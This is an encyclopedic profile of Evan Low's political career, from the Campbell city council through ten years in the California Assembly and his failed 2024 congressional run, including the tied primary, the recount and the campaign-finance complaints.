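# Evan Low: political career from Campbell city council to the California Assembly and the LGBTQ+ Victory Fund

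## How did Evan Low rise from the Campbell city council to the Assembly?

Evan Low (born June 5, 1983) is a Democratic politician from Silicon Valley. He sat on the city council of Campbell, a suburb of about 40,000 people next to San Jose, from 2006 to 2014, and served two one-year terms as mayor, beginning in December 2009 and December 2012. He served in the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, from December 1, 2014 to December 2, 2024, representing the 28th district until 2022 and the 26th after that. He ran for Congress in 2024 and lost. Since March 2025 he has led the LGBTQ+ Victory Fund, a national political committee that backs LGBTQ+ candidates, and the Victory Institute, its affiliated training organisation.

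Low grew up in San Jose and earned an associate degree from De Anza College in Cupertino, a bachelor's degree in political science from San José State University, and, in 2008, a certificate from an executive course at Harvard's Kennedy School, according to Ballotpedia's *Evan Low*. Vote Smart lists a former job as director of government and public affairs at the Volunteer Center of Silicon Valley. By late 2009 he was working full time as senior district representative for Paul Fong, a Democratic assemblyman from Sunnyvale, according to The Advocate (2009). District representatives work with residents and local groups in a legislator's home district. Low held that job while he sat on the council, and he eventually won Fong's seat.

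### The council races of 2004 and 2006

Low described his start in politics in an April 2011 talk to teenagers, which Nookala (2011) covered for a student newspaper in *Former mayor of Campbell inspires Saratoga teens*. His run for council began as his senior project at San José State. At a council meeting, he saw nobody who represented young people, although by his count Campbell had the youngest population of the 15 cities in Santa Clara County, with an average age of 35. He took up affordable housing because younger residents were struggling with rents. When he went door to door, many people had trouble taking him seriously.

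Low lost in 2004, by 1 percent according to his own account. He gave his age as 20, though he turned 21 that June. The Victory Fund had endorsed him in that race, he recalled two decades later in Metro Weekly's *Exclusive Interview*. After the loss, people advised him to work his way up by getting appointed to a city board or commission. He applied eight times and was never appointed.

Low ran again in November 2006 and won at age 23. Before Low had held any office, Gavin Newsom, then mayor of San Francisco, had proclaimed Low's 23rd birthday, June 5 of that year, "Evan Low Day".

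Low ran on suburban issues. A few months after taking his seat, he told Windy City Times that he had campaigned on libraries, which he tied to education and property values, and on getting the city to work with schools and other public bodies. He also wanted partnerships with technology companies, and cited Google's free wireless service in Mountain View and Apple's free recycling in Cupertino. He said he had also run to improve representation, because Asian Americans were Campbell's second-largest group and he thought nobody on the council spoke for the city's newer families. Some of the hate mail he received attacked a "homosexual agenda" and some attacked "Chinese interests". He responded that a council deals with potholes, fences and traffic signals, which are not gay or straight issues.

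### Two terms as mayor

Campbell's voters elect five council members citywide to four-year terms, and each year the council selects one of its members as mayor by majority vote, according to the city's *Comprehensive Annual Financial Report* for 2013. The mayor therefore has a short term and no separate mandate from the voters. The council also appoints a city manager, who prepares the budget.

On December 1, 2009, the council promoted Low from vice mayor to mayor. He was 26 and succeeded Jane Kennedy, whose term had expired, according to NBC Bay Area's *Evan Low Is on a Political High*. His term would last one year, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story that Kincaid (2009) quoted the next day in *Campbell's new mayor is gay*.

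The city's lists of officials show a break in Low's time as mayor, although some later references have him holding the office continuously from 2009 to 2014. The City of Campbell's 2011 report lists Jason Baker as mayor on July 1, 2011, and Low as an ordinary council member. The mayor's year then ran from November to November, so Low's first term had ended in late 2010. He was vice mayor again by the autumn of 2012, and that December his colleagues made him mayor again at a ceremony attended by San Francisco's mayor, Ed Lee, according to San Jose Inside's *Campbell Leadership Breaks New Ground*. He was still mayor on July 1, 2013. The City of Campbell's 2014 report lists Richard Waterman as mayor a year later, with Low again a council member.

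So he had two terms of about a year each, with two years between them. Plenty of profiles get this wrong:

- Quan, in *Evan Low*, a student profile from San Francisco State University, makes him mayor from 2010 to 2014 and ends his council service in 2010. In fact he began a second council term that year. The endorsement committee of the Santa Clara County Democratic Party (2010) had recommended him and Waterman for the Campbell council in September.
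- Queer Silicon Valley's *Evan Low* (2006), a local-history entry filed under the date of his first win, gives his mayoral years as 2010 and 2014. On the same site, Queer Silicon Valley's *Rich Waterman* (2010) assigns 2014 to Waterman as well.
- De Anza's student newspaper still called him the current mayor in November 2014, in La Voz's *Evan Low election* (2014). His second term had been over for eleven months.

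Low has added to the confusion himself. In a 2024 candidate survey for Ballotpedia, he wrote that when he was "first elected to Campbell City Council" he was the youngest openly gay and Asian American mayor in the nation. But he joined the council at 23 and did not become mayor until he was 26. Any account that has him winning in 2004 or serving as mayor at 23 is mistaken.

The claims that he was the "first" or the "youngest" need the same care, because they grow with retelling.

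The claims about Campbell's council are the most secure. Low's official biography, in the version on Future Caucus' *CA Assemb. Evan Low*, calls him the first Asian American elected to the council. A 2009 media advisory, relayed in Angry Asian Man's *evan low expected to be the youngest asian american mayor* (2009), more narrowly calls him its first Chinese American member, and adds that he was its first openly gay member and its youngest ever. These statements come from publicity material, but they concern one small council and no account from the time disputes them. The advisory also says he was California's youngest openly gay elected official in 2006, but it is weak evidence for a claim about the whole state.

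The Chronicle's description of Low as "one of the youngest gay and youngest Asian American mayors in the country" is the best supported. The Advocate used similar wording. NBC Bay Area omitted "one of", while Fridae's *Meet Evan Low* (2009), a web profile, said only that he was "believed to be" the youngest openly gay mayor. He may well have been, but none of these reports compared his age with that of other mayors. San Jose Inside went furthest in 2012, calling him the first openly gay Asian American politician in the country. Nothing in the 2009 coverage supports that claim, so it should be dropped.

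Low's selection as mayor was still unusual for Campbell. The city was 70 percent white and 11 percent Asian and had a small gay community, according to Chronicle figures in Angry Asian Man's *evan low sworn in as mayor of campbell* (2009).

### Council work

Low's official biography credits him with helping to balance the city budget without eliminating vital services, streaming council meetings online and simplifying business licensing. Its most specific claim is that he "championed and negotiated" a pension reform plan that made Campbell the first city in the county to pass such a measure. These decisions required a council majority, so the biography may overstate his individual role.

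The city's accounts do support the part about the budget. Campbell prepares each budget between December and June, so work on the 2010–11 budget fell almost entirely within Low's first term as mayor. The city also drew up a plan to rebuild its Reserve for Economic Fluctuations, its savings for a downturn, to a target of $6 million. The reserve held $5 million in June 2011, and the plan allowed five more years to raise the rest. It reached the target by June 2013, halfway through Low's second term. Several people deserve credit for this, as does the economy. The city manager proposes the budget, Low had one of five votes, and Campbell's sales tax revenue rose from about $10.5 million to $12.6 million between the 2011 and 2013 accounts.

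He was more vulnerable on gay rights. When he announced his opposition to Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California, he received hate mail and threats of a recall, according to a news report reproduced in *Celebrity Friday* (Buckmire, 2009). San Jose Inside reported that a woman accosted him over his sexual orientation at Campbell's Oktoberfest in the autumn of 2012. He kept his standing on the council, which made him mayor after each episode.

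Low also worked outside city hall during his second term. According to Vote Smart, he taught American government in the De Anza college district in 2013 and 2014, and led the National League of Cities' group for Asian Pacific American municipal officials starting in 2013.

### The 2014 Assembly race

The Assembly has 80 members, each elected from a single district for two years. At the time of his April 2011 talk, Low was already a candidate for 2012, and he named health care and education as the issues he wanted to take up. Then a citizens' commission redrew the state's districts. Fong's 22nd district became the 28th, and he lost three-quarters of his old territory, San Jose Inside reported. The new district included Campbell, so if Low ran there in 2012, he would have to run against Fong, the assemblyman he had worked for. He did not run that year, and by the end of 2012 he was planning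 to run for Fong's seat in 2014.

California fills such seats through a top-two primary. All the candidates share one ballot in June, whatever their party, and every voter may pick any of them. The two with the most votes go on to November, even if both belong to the same party. Under separate party primaries, by contrast, each party's voters pick their own nominee. Four people ran in the 28th district, two from each party, and Ballotpedia gives these results:

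| Candidate | Party | Primary, June 3 | General election, November 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Low | Democratic | 30,807 (39.7%) | 71,239 (59.4%) |
| Chuck Page | Republican | 20,895 (26.9%) | 48,645 (40.6%) |
| Barry Chang | Democratic | 19,156 (24.7%) | did not advance |
| Michael Hunsweck | Republican | 6,732 (8.7%) | did not advance |

Low finished first in June by almost 10,000 votes, and Page beat Chang for second place by 1,739 votes out of 77,590. That result helped Low considerably, because the two Democrats, Low and Chang, had together won 64.4 percent of the vote, making a Republican the easier opponent in November. If Chang had finished second, Low would have faced a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans who had voted for Page and Hunsweck could have decided the election.

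Instead he faced a Republican, Page, in November and won by 22,594 votes. His share was five points below his and Chang's combined share in June. Some of Chang's supporters may have voted for Page or stayed home, or the larger November electorate may have leaned more Republican, but the vote totals alone don't show which.

Low had the endorsements of a party favourite. Newsom, by then lieutenant governor, backed him, as did State Controller John Chiang, State Senator Ted Lieu, the mayors of San Francisco and Sunnyvale, and fifteen sitting Assembly members, including Fong, Toni Atkins and Anthony Rendon. Atkins and Rendon later served as Speaker during Low's first years in the Assembly, and Atkins made him an assistant majority whip before the end of 2014.

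His council record included pension changes, a restored budget reserve and less paperwork for small firms, which gave him something to offer voters outside the party's base. The district ran from Cupertino and western San Jose to the wealthy hill towns of Saratoga, Los Gatos and Monte Sereno. After the win he told La Voz that he hoped "to focus on the issues important to our region".

Low took office at 31. His official biography, as reproduced in the California Legislative LGBTQ Caucus' *Assemblymember Evan Low*, calls him the youngest Asian American elected to the Assembly in state history. That claim applies only to the Assembly and as of 2014. Quan's profile broadens it to the youngest legislator of any background ever elected in California, which the biography does not claim.

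## What did he do in ten years in the Assembly?

Low was in the Democratic majority for all ten years he served in the Assembly, and his influence depended heavily on the Speaker, who assigns the chamber's jobs. Speaker Atkins had made him an assistant majority whip, who helps round up votes for the party. Rendon kept him in that role after succeeding her in March 2016, according to *Ch-Ch-Changes* (2016), a bulletin from CSAC, the association of California's counties.

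Low won re-election in the 28th district with 70.0 percent of the vote in 2016, 71.1 percent in 2018 and 71.6 percent in 2020, each time against a Republican. Redistricting then moved Campbell into the district of Marc Berman, a fellow Democrat, so in 2022 Low ran in the new 26th district, around Sunnyvale, Cupertino and Santa Clara, and won with 74.0 percent.

### Committee and caucus posts

Low's most powerful post was chair of the Business and Professions Committee, which handles bills on licensed occupations and the boards that regulate them. He replaced Rudy Salas as chair in April 2017, according to the Assembly Democratic Caucus' *Speaker Rendon Announces Assembly Committee Changes* (2017). Some references date his appointment to March 2016, but the CSAC bulletin shows that Rendon gave the chair to Salas that month. Before the 2017 change, Low chaired the Elections and Redistricting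 Committee, according to a list of chairs from California Newswire. Berman succeeded him there.

Bills normally have to pass a policy committee before the full Assembly votes on them, so a committee chair has some say over which ones survive. Capitol Weekly's *Assembly power line-up takes shape* describes the job as "more than ceremonial" for that reason. An article on the Word & Brown website calls Business and Professions a "juice" committee, Capitol slang for one whose decisions matter to interests with money to give. It also notes that Rendon had often talked about moving authority from the Speaker's office to the chairs. Low's committee oversaw the state medical board, nursing and the pharmaceutical industry, and under him it worked on rules for legal cannabis.

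In the 2017–18 session, Governor Jerry Brown signed more bills by Low than by any other legislator. But that total counts minor and major bills equally, and Low chaired a committee that oversees licensing boards, a role that involves many routine bills.

Low also led several caucuses, which are groups of legislators organised around a shared identity or interest, with no formal power over bills. He chaired the LGBTQ Caucus in 2017–18 and 2021–22, and the Asian American and Pacific Islander Caucus. In 2015 he co-founded the California Legislative Technology and Innovation Caucus, or Tech Caucus.

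### The 2021 removal

On November 17, 2021, Rendon wrote to the Assembly's chief clerk that Berman would replace Low as chair of Business and Professions. He also removed Low from the committee. Rendon gave no reason in the letter, which appears in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2021). A source told the Bay Area Reporter, an LGBTQ newspaper, that Low got no warning or courtesy call. Low and Berman were in Washington that week with a Tech Caucus delegation. Assembly rules allow each member to chair only one committee per session, so Low now chaired none, though he kept his seats on four other committees.

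LGBTQ and Asian American groups objected at once. Equality California, the state's main LGBTQ advocacy group, called the removal an example of people of color "being sidelined from leadership roles". BAYMEC, which works to elect LGBTQ candidates in the South Bay, noted that Low had been the Assembly's only openly LGBTQ Asian American committee chair. Annise Parker, who then held Low's current job at the Victory Institute, accepted that a Speaker may replace any chair but said Rendon had a responsibility to explain why. None of these groups called for Rendon to lose the speakership.

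Rendon's office told San José Spotlight (2021) that he made periodic changes to the committee chairs. In his own statement, Rendon praised Berman's "commitment to the Democratic Caucus" and his grasp of the committee's work. But a source close to Low told the outlet that Democrats unhappy with Rendon's handling of pandemic legislation had secretly urged Low to run for Speaker that summer, and that Rendon removed him even though he turned them down. The Bay Area Reporter heard a similar account, which added that Low preferred to wait until Rendon stepped down. Low had hosted a fundraiser that autumn that brought in a reported $120,000 for Rendon. ABC10's *Asm. Evan Low removed as chair of a committee 'without explanation'* also cites someone in the legislature who described the removal as an act of revenge.

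The speakership story is plausible, and Rendon's emphasis on loyalty fits it. But it comes from anonymous sources, at least one of them on Low's side, and the three outlets may have spoken to the same person. Rendon's spokesperson did not answer the Bay Area Reporter's question about it. There is less evidence that Rendon acted because of Low's identity. The groups mainly objected to who was left in the leadership, and that objection holds whatever Rendon's motive was.

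Low did not fight the decision in public. He called the chairmanship an honor and said he would serve "in any capacity".

### AB 1887, the travel ban

Low's best-known law, AB 1887, responded to HB2, a 2016 North Carolina law. Fortune (2016) reported that HB2 barred people in public buildings from using bathrooms that did not match their sex at birth and stopped local governments from passing new anti-discrimination rules. New York State, San Francisco and others had already restricted official travel to states with such laws. AB 1887 wrote a travel restriction into California law and extended it to any state that passed similar laws in the future.

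The California Legislature's *AB 1887* (2016) barred state agencies, the public universities and the Legislature from requiring their people to travel to a state with an anti-LGBTQ law, and from approving state-funded travel there. The ban applied to any state that had passed such a law after June 26, 2015, the day the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. A law counted if it removed existing protections against discrimination or authorised discrimination, including through a religious exemption. The Attorney General kept a public list of these states, and the ban on each one lasted as long as its law did. The seven exceptions included litigation, tax collection, contracts that predated 2017 and the protection of public health.

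A press release from the Assembly Democratic Caucus (2016) included two arguments for the ban when Brown signed it in September 2016. Low argued mostly that California's tax dollars should not "help fund bigotry and hatred". Rick Zbur, then the head of Equality California, argued that the ban would also work as a deterrent because the world's sixth-largest economy stood behind it.

The ban was meant to deter states from passing such laws by making them costly, but it did not work well. It began in 2017 with four states, Kansas, Mississippi, North Carolina and Tennessee, and by September 2023 it covered 26, more than half the country, the Associated Press (2023) reported. Some other legislatures may have held back because of it.

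The complicity argument does not depend on changing anyone's mind, but it must be weighed against the ban's harm to Californians. None of the seven exceptions mentioned sports or academic research, so public university teams and scholars had to find other money for trips to states such as Arizona and Utah. The ban also interfered with abortion policy after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. California could pay for a woman to travel there for an abortion, but not for her trip home to a listed state. The Los Angeles Times editorial *It's time to scrap California's ineffective travel ban to anti-LGBTQ states* (2023) concluded that the law did more harm to California than to its targets.

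Atkins, by then the leader of the State Senate, introduced SB 447 in 2023 to replace the ban with an advertising campaign for LGBTQ inclusion in other states. Zbur, who had moved to the Assembly, now argued that the ban had isolated California. Bajko found in *LGBTQ leaders mostly OK with repealing travel ban* that LGBTQ leaders elsewhere mostly agreed. Gia Pacheco, who worked for a Latina transgender group in Houston, called the ban "just for show". Danica Roem, a transgender state legislator in Virginia, wanted Californians to be able to come and help. Ricardo Martinez of Equality Texas, the only out-of-state dissenter, thought repeal would send the wrong message in a year of record anti-LGBTQ legislation.

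Low was only partly persuaded. In early March 2023 he was still defending his law, according to Bajko's *CA Senate leader Atkins moves to end state's LGBTQ travel ban*. After Atkins announced her bill, he told KQED that he supported the advertising campaign but that the state should not "completely end" the ban without an alternative. The alternative in SB 447 was thin, because the campaign would run on private donations, plus state money if any was available. Low did not vote for the repeal, according to Koseff's *End state travel ban*. Governor Newsom signed SB 447 on September 13, 2023, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Signs Legislation 9.13.23* (2023).

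### AB 57, names on translated ballots

AB 57, which Newsom signed in July 2019, addressed how candidates' names appear on the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ballots that some California voters request. Candidates who already had a name in Chinese characters could be listed under a phonetic version of their English name instead. Fiona Ma, a Chinese American politician, had appeared as "Fei O Na Ma", which imitates the sound of "Fiona".

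The law, which took effect in 2020, lets candidates who were born with a name in a character-based language use that name on the translated ballot. All other candidates get a phonetic version of their name unless they can show that the community already knows them by a different one. This makes it harder for them to invent a flattering name for an election.

### AB 2098, doctors and COVID-19 misinformation

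Low carried AB 2098 in 2022, after losing his seat on the committee that oversees the medical board. The California Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, sponsored the bill. Its supporters had in mind doctors who promoted ivermectin, an anti-parasitic drug unproven against COVID-19, or who told patients that vaccines cause infertility. Poison control centers had seen a spike in calls from people who had taken ivermectin, according to CalMatters' *Disciplinary action for COVID disinformation*.

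The law made it "unprofessional conduct" for a doctor to give a patient misinformation about COVID-19 while treating or advising them. Unprofessional conduct was already a ground for discipline, so the state's two medical boards could enforce the new rule with their existing powers. The law did not cover what doctors told the public, for example on television or social media.

The problem was the definition of misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". The standard of care is a familiar legal term for the skill and care that doctors ordinarily use in similar circumstances. "Scientific consensus" had no such settled meaning, and it is unclear how the two phrases fit together.

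Two federal judges read the definition differently. In December 2022, Fred Slaughter in Santa Ana read it as three separate tests, so that a doctor broke the law only if the information was false, went against the consensus and fell short of the standard of care. He refused to block the law.

Judge William Shubb of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in Sacramento, blocked the law in part on January 25, 2023, less than a month after it took effect. In his *Memorandum and Order re* (2023), he called the definition "grammatically incoherent" and held that Slaughter's reading would amount to rewriting it. He asked who decides that a consensus exists, how many experts have to agree, in what part of the world, and how recently. The state's lawyers answered that some things are beyond dispute, such as that a virus causes measles. Shubb replied that the law applied to a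 new disease and that the science on it kept changing. At the hearing, the state's lawyer had declined to say what specific conduct the law might prohibit.

Shubb's order protected only the plaintiffs, their members and the people they represented, so the law stayed in force for most doctors in California. Some later accounts say incorrectly that he stopped the state from disciplining any doctor under it. Shubb found that the law was probably too vague and did not rule on the plaintiffs' free speech claims.

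When Newsom signed the bill, he had tried to answer the free speech worry by describing it as "narrowly tailored" to doctors who acted with malicious intent or clearly departed from the standard of care (Office of the Governor of California, 2022). KFF Health News' *California's Covid Misinformation Law Is Entangled in Lawsuits, Conflicting Rulings* reported that Christine Cassel, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, also expected the boards to use the law only in flagrant cases. But the text required intent only for "disinformation", a separate category. A doctor who gave honest but mistaken advice had to rely on a court adopting Slaughter's reading, or on the boards' restraint.

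Vaccine sceptics were not the law's only critics. The Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which did not oppose vaccination, argued that doctors who feared for their licences would speak less frankly. Leana Wen, a former president of Planned Parenthood, warned that the law could make care worse.

Opponents also asked why the state needed the law, since the boards could already discipline doctors for substandard care. This objection is harder to answer. If all three of Slaughter's tests applied, the law covered only conduct that the boards could probably punish anyway, and if they did not all apply, it was open to Shubb's criticism. An Assembly analysis had conceded that the boards might already have the power, but argued that spelling it out would discourage doctors from undermining public health. The boards did seem to need prodding, since only about 3 percent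 of nearly 90,000 complaints to the Medical Board of California over a decade had ended in discipline. But a board that seldom uses its existing powers may not use a new one either, and the law may still lead cautious doctors to keep quiet.

The Legislature repealed the law within a year of its taking effect. On September 30, 2023, exactly a year after signing AB 2098, Newsom signed SB 815, a bill that renewed the medical board and removed Low's provision. Richard Roth, the senator who carried SB 815, told Woolfolk in *Gov. Newsom signs bill repealing doctor-muzzling COVID misinformation law* that the repeal language was not his and that nobody had told him whose it was. Roth, a lawyer, thought Shubb's injunction had doomed the law. Low responded that the medical board could still hold doctors accountable for misinforming patients about COVID-19 treatments, which was one of the arguments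 his opponents had made against the bill.

In 2024, a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to Slaughter's ruling as moot because the law was no longer in effect, according to Justia's *McDonald v. Lawson* (2024). This left the disagreement between the two judges unresolved.

### Technology and AI

Low's district was home to much of the technology industry. The Internet Association, TechNet and the trade groups for computing and wireless companies each named him legislator of the year. The state's district attorneys and two college faculty groups gave him the same honor. Such awards mostly show that a group found a lawmaker helpful. A technology nonprofit that he operated was later involved in a state ethics fine.

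He also has a reputation for shaping how the Legislature dealt with Uber and Lyft, but the claim is vague. The main dispute was over whether their drivers were employees or independent contractors. Another Democrat, Lorena Gonzalez, wrote the central law on the issue, AB 5 of 2019. Voters exempted app-based drivers from it in 2020 by passing Proposition 22.

On January 15, 2020, Low became a national co-chair of Andrew Yang's presidential campaign. Yang, an entrepreneur seeking the Democratic nomination, warned that automation would destroy jobs and promised every adult $1,000 a month. Yang left the race on February 11, less than four weeks after Low became co-chair.

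Low introduced his own bill to regulate AI on February 16, 2024, in his last year in office and weeks before his congressional primary. The California Legislature's *AB 3050* (2024) would have required the state's Department of Technology to set standards for watermarks that identify content as AI-made. At a minimum, the watermarks would have had to include information about where the content came from. Starting a year after the department issued its rules, organisations would have needed a watermark on any AI material they produced that impersonated real people or that they presented as original work, such as songs or news. The department could have added further categories.

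The bill also dealt with deepfakes, realistic fakes of a person's face or voice. Anyone who made one without that person's permission would be liable for the harm it caused.

The first draft had some large gaps. It set no deadline for the department's rules, so the watermark requirement might never have started. The fine for breaking it was between $250 and $500, a trivial sum for a large company, and it was unclear from the text whether the fine applied to each item or only once. The duty fell on whoever produced the material, so a small business that used an image generator could have been responsible for the watermark while the generator's maker was not. The deepfake clause also had no exception for satire or news reporting.

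Lawmakers usually fix problems like these in committee, but the Assembly took no further action on AB 3050 after referring it to the privacy and judiciary committees on March 21, 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 3050* (2024), which lists the bill as failed. That September, California enacted another bill on the subject, SB 942. It put the duties on the companies behind generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer free tools for detecting AI content, according to Data Protection Report.

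## Why did his 2024 run for Congress fail?

Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who had represented the area in Congress for more than 30 years, chose not to run again in 2024. Her seat, California's 16th district, covered Palo Alto, Mountain View and part of San José, and was so Democratic that another Democrat was almost certain to replace her. Low entered the race on December 4, 2023. California does not let a candidate run for two offices at once, so he had to give up his Assembly seat.

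He had ten opponents. His main rivals were two fellow Democrats, former San José mayor Sam Liccardo and Santa Clara County supervisor Joe Simitian, who had also held state office.

### Platform and backers

Low ran as the experienced local candidate. In campaign material that Ballotpedia reproduces, he said he had represented parts of the district for six years and described himself as the candidate who lived there. Liccardo lived outside the district. Low promised to defend abortion rights, wanted universal background checks for gun buyers, and hoped to work towards Medicare for All, a single public health insurance system. He also wanted to raise the cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes to help Silicon Valley homeowners.

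His technology platform, which he called an "Acceleration Agenda", was friendly to the industry. It included research tax credits, more visas for skilled technologists and "market-forward" policies on AI and digital currency. He was most specific about cryptocurrency, arguing that securities laws from 1933 did not fit it and that Congress should define when a digital asset is a security or a commodity. He was vaguer about AI. He wanted people to use it more "while preserving human centered control", suggested it could help predict wildfires, and hoped to work on AI discrimination from a seat on a House technology subcommittee. He also warned that automation threatened millions of jobs, as Andrew Yang had in 2020.

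Most of the party establishment supported Low. The California Democratic Party endorsed him, as did the state's labor federation, its largest teachers' union, Equality California and Ro Khanna, the congressman from the neighbouring 17th district. Eshoo, however, endorsed Simitian. Liccardo's endorsers, as listed in his campaign's *9 Members of Congress Call on Assemblymember Evan Low*, included the region's four largest daily newspapers, the Sierra Club, two construction unions and the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats. These endorsements suggest that Liccardo ran somewhat to Low's right. A tough-on-crime ballot initiative also divided the Democratic candidates, according to headlines in KQED's *Sam Liccardo Defeats Evan Low in Contentious South Bay Race for Congress*.

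Low's campaign raised $3.7 million and spent nearly all of it. The Viejas Band of Kumeyaay Indians, a tribe with a casino in San Diego County, also bought $60,000 in radio ads for him after he voted for a bill it supported. A campaigner for cleaner government told Local News Matters that this looked like payback, though there was no evidence that Low had promised his vote in exchange. San José Spotlight reported that Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, gave far more, $2 million, to a super PAC supporting Liccardo. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate their spending with a candidate.

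### The tie

Liccardo finished first in the March 5, 2024, primary with only 21.1 percent, because nine Democrats and two Republicans split the vote. Low and Simitian swapped second place several times over nearly a month of counting and finished with 30,249 votes each.

California's top-two primary has no tie-breaker for second place, so everyone who ties for it advances. Liccardo, Low and Simitian would all have been on the ballot in November, in the first three-way general election since the system began in 2012. With no runoff afterwards, the winner could have taken the seat with little more than a third of the vote.

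Low was lucky to get that far. The two Republicans, Peter Ohtaki and Karl Ryan, won 34,846 votes between them. If a single Republican had run and won all of those votes, Low would have finished third.

### The recount

California does not pay for automatic recounts in close races, but any voter can request one if they cover the cost. On April 9, Jonathan Padilla, a technology entrepreneur, requested one. He had been finance director of Liccardo's 2014 campaign for mayor and had given $1,000 to Liccardo's congressional campaign in December, according to KQED's *Requests for Recount Could Upend Silicon Valley Race for Congress*.

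Padilla filed the recount request on Low's behalf, even though Low opposed it. Low's lawyers tried to stop the recount by arguing that Padilla's side had missed deadlines. The Secretary of State's lawyers ruled that Padilla could not get his money back even if Low pulled ahead, because the tie had already put Low on the November ballot, as KQED reported in *Evan Low Advances in Silicon Valley Congressional Race*.

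Count the Vote, a super PAC that Padilla helped create and that registered on the day of his request, paid the two counties more than $300,000 for the recount. Its donors stayed secret until July, long after the recount was over. San José Spotlight then found that the largest was Neighbors for Results, another super PAC, which gave $102,000. Neighbors for Results had also spent $516,997 supporting Liccardo, and its biggest donor was Bloomberg. The largest individual donor to Count the Vote was Christian Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple.

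So a group working to elect Liccardo paid for roughly a third of the recount. That does not prove that Liccardo or his staff were involved. A complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law in federal races, alleged illegal coordination. It cited, among other evidence, that lawyers from one firm served as treasurers of both super PACs, according to San José Spotlight's *Federal complaint filed against San Jose congressional candidate Sam Liccardo*. Liccardo denied that anyone in his campaign had talked to Padilla or his donors about the recount, and said a candidate's supporters are behind every committee of this kind. His campaign did pay lawyers to observe the counting, which its spokesperson called standard practice.

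Padilla said he wanted an accurate count and a winner with majority support. Low's side said Padilla wanted to clear the field for Liccardo. Khanna called the recount "a crass political ploy".

A two-person race was less clearly an advantage for Liccardo than Low's allies suggested, because front-runners often do better against a divided opposition. Liccardo stood to gain only if enough of the eliminated candidate's supporters preferred him to his remaining opponent, as his backers may have believed they would. Nobody knows how a three-way race would have ended, and Low, who fought the recount, also gained from it by becoming the only alternative to Liccardo.

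The counties ran the ballots through the same type of machines again, starting on April 15. The County of Santa Clara Registrar of Voters' *Registrar of Voters Completes Recount for Congressional District 16 Race* (2024) explains how a second count of the same election can produce different totals:

- Staff had left 19 valid ballots out of the first count. An operator had pressed the wrong button and cancelled a batch of 12, and the other seven went missing after machines jammed or misfed.
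- Similar machine trouble had led staff to count three ballots twice.
- Observers challenged 45 ballots that officials had rejected, and the registrar accepted seven of them. Six came from people who had registered late and left a citizenship box blank, but who had another valid registration on file. The seventh had a signature that officials now judged to be a match.
- Some voters had marked their ballots in unusual ways, and officials read a few of those marks differently the second time.

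San Mateo County accepted seven more ballots, which gave Low one extra vote. The final result came on May 1:

| Candidate | First count | After recount | General election, November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Liccardo | 38,489 | 38,492 | 179,583 (58.2%) |
| Evan Low | 30,249 | 30,261 | 128,893 (41.8%) |
| Joe Simitian | 30,249 | 30,256 | did not advance |

Low beat Simitian by 1,318 votes in Santa Clara County and lost to him by 1,313 in San Mateo County, which gave him a five-vote win overall. The batch that one operator cancelled by mistake held more than twice that many ballots.

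### The complaint over state campaign money

In early October, Defend the Vote, a voting rights group that had endorsed Liccardo and given him $2,500, filed an FEC complaint against Low. In it, Lemek (2024), the group's executive director, accused Low of paying for congressional campaign ads from his state account, Evan Low for Assembly 2024.

Federal candidates could take no more than $3,300 per election from an individual donor, and nothing directly from companies or unions. California's rules are looser, and Low's state account had accepted $5,500 each from Anheuser-Busch and Sempra Energy, and smaller sums from companies such as Gilead, Eli Lilly and Airbnb. Federal law bars state politicians from spending such money in connection with a federal election, or on public advertising that promotes a federal candidate, because they could otherwise use it to get around the federal limits.

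The committee reported to the FEC that the first ads cost about $35,000. They ran on Sing Tao, a Chinese-language media group in the Bay Area. Its YouTube visitors also saw a video in which Low walked along to upbeat music and listed what he had done in the Assembly, repeating "I've fought for you". He ended by thanking the voters of Assembly District 26 and did not mention Congress.

Low's campaign called the complaint "false and meritless" and a distraction by Liccardo's supporters, according to San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley lawmaker faces second federal elections complaint*. The campaign said that state law let him use campaign funds to communicate with his constituents and that the ads did only that.

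This defence had a precedent in the case of Kevin Mullin, another assemblyman who ran for Congress. Mullin had used state money for a legislative update and a holiday card, and the FEC found no reason to believe he had broken the law. But he had sent these mailings only to his Assembly constituents, and before he declared for Congress. Low's ads ran about two weeks before voters were due to receive their ballots. Lemek estimated that only 4 percent of the congressional district's voters lived in Low's Assembly district, and noted that Low had no apparent history of running such ads.

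The text of the video supports Low, but the timing and the audience count against him. Any regional radio station reaches people outside a single Assembly district, so Low's ads would inevitably reach some of them too. That excuse is weaker for a new kind of advertising that began just before an election. State law allowed the spending, but this does not help Low because the complaint was about federal law.

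Low then spent far more on ads. Defend the Vote said it would amend its complaint to add another $540,000, according to San Jose Inside's *Defend the Vote Adds More Beef to its FEC Complaint*, which brought the disputed total to nearly $600,000. The group said these ads also targeted voters in the congressional district. The FCC's *Political Files* (2024), records that broadcasters keep for the federal communications regulator, list a contract with San Francisco television station KRON for October 5 to 27 under the name "Evan Low for State Assembly", an office he was no longer seeking.

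Liccardo's campaign used this against Low, publicising a protest letter from nine national Democrats and holding a press conference at which San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, put the illegal spending at $1.6 million. That figure is wrong, or at least misleading, because the campaign's *National, Local Leaders Call on Evan Low's to Stop Breaking the Law* gives $1.6 million as the size of Low's whole state committee.

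No FEC ruling on the advertising had come to light by early December 2026. The commission voted 4–0 to dismiss a different complaint against Low, according to the FEC's *MUR #8306*. In that complaint, Ann Ravel, a former FEC chair, alleged that his campaign had used a nonprofit's email list. The commission dropped the case because of its priorities and did not decide whether Low had broken the law. It also voted 4–0 to dismiss allegations that Dave Min, a state senator running for Congress, had broken the same limits on state money that Defend the Vote cited, according to the FEC's *MUR #8205*. Low might have hoped for similar treatment, though the facts of the two cases may differ.

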